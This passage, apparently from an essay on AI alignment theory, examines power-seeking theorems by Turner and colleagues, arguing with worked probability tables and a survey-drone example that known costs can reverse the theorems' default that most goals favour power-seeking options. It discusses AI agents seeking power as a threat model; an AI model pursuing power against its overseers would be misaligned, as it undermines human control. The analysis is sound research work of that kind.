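The best defence of counting goals is that the theorems give only starting odds, which further information can change. Turner and colleagues describe what to expect of an arbitrary reward function "in the absence of prior information". They note that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't lead to harmful power-seeking.

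The odds also show how much information it would take to tip the balance towards the smaller set. If n goals favour the larger set for every one that favours the smaller, the goals that favour the smaller set must on average be more than n times as likely as those that favour the larger. In the Pac-Man table, n is 2, so a designer only has to make each goal that favours death just over twice as likely as each of the others. If n is 500, the designer has to make such goals more than 500 times as likely on average.

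Thorstad replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and that anyone who thinks good choices will be difficult has to argue for it. Dreamland adds the problem that n depends on how finely the modeller describes each side. Still, the default is reasonable for someone who knows nothing that distinguishes the outcomes.

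A known cost does distinguish them. Take one outcome A on the left and two, B and C, on the right, with independent uniform values between 0 and 1, and suppose that two of the three carry a price of 0.5. The theorem of Turner and colleagues applies to whole distributions over goals as well as to single goals, and permuting this distribution moves the price around:

| Outcomes that carry the price | Share of agents better off going right |
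|---|---|
| B and C | 20.8% |
| A and B | 89.6% |
| A and C | 89.6% |

Most agents are better off going right in two of the three distributions, consistent with the theorem, and the average share across all three is two thirds. We can use that average if we don't know which options have the cost. If we know that B and C have it, we should use the first row, where 79% of agents are better off going left. The theorem is still true, but its majority comes from the other two distributions, which we have already ruled out.

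Going right can be less likely than not to be the better choice even when we are unsure whether B and C carry a price. Suppose there is either a price of 0.5 on B and C or no price at all. The probability that going right is better is 66.7% if there is certainly no price and 20.8% if there certainly is one. It drops below one half once the chance of the price exceeds 4/11, or about 36%.

A smaller cost may not change the default. With a cost of 0.1 on B and C, 56.7% of agents still do better by going right. So the reply from ignorance can still hold when a cost is known, but only as a claim about what remains unknown. The modeller has to fix the cost, permute the rest and count again, and the result will be less general than the original theorem. Tarsney warns that results which depend on substantial assumptions about final goals give only limited support to the claim that power is useful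 for a wide range of them. But for predicting one agent's choice, a narrow result that includes the cost is better than a general one without it.

### Checking the class of goals

A survey drone can land at its base or fly on to one of six fields. Nobody knows which customer's goal it will have.

1. List what all plausible goals agree on. Here, every customer counts the wear from a longer flight as a loss of 0.35, on a scale where outcomes are worth between 0 and 1.
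2. Merge outcomes that every plausible goal values alike. Three of the fields are neighbouring plots of the same crop, and one survey serves as well as another, so the six fields count as four outcomes.
3. Try a swap on one goal, with the cost included. Exchanging the base with a field charges the wear to a drone that lands and spares one that flies on. No customer has such a goal, so the full orbit is the wrong class.
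4. Hold the agreed facts fixed and count over the rest. If the values are otherwise independent and uniform, the price formula gives 4/5 − 0.35 + 0.35⁵/5, or about 45%, so most goals favour landing. Counting all six fields separately would have given 51%, and ignoring the wear as well would have given 86%.
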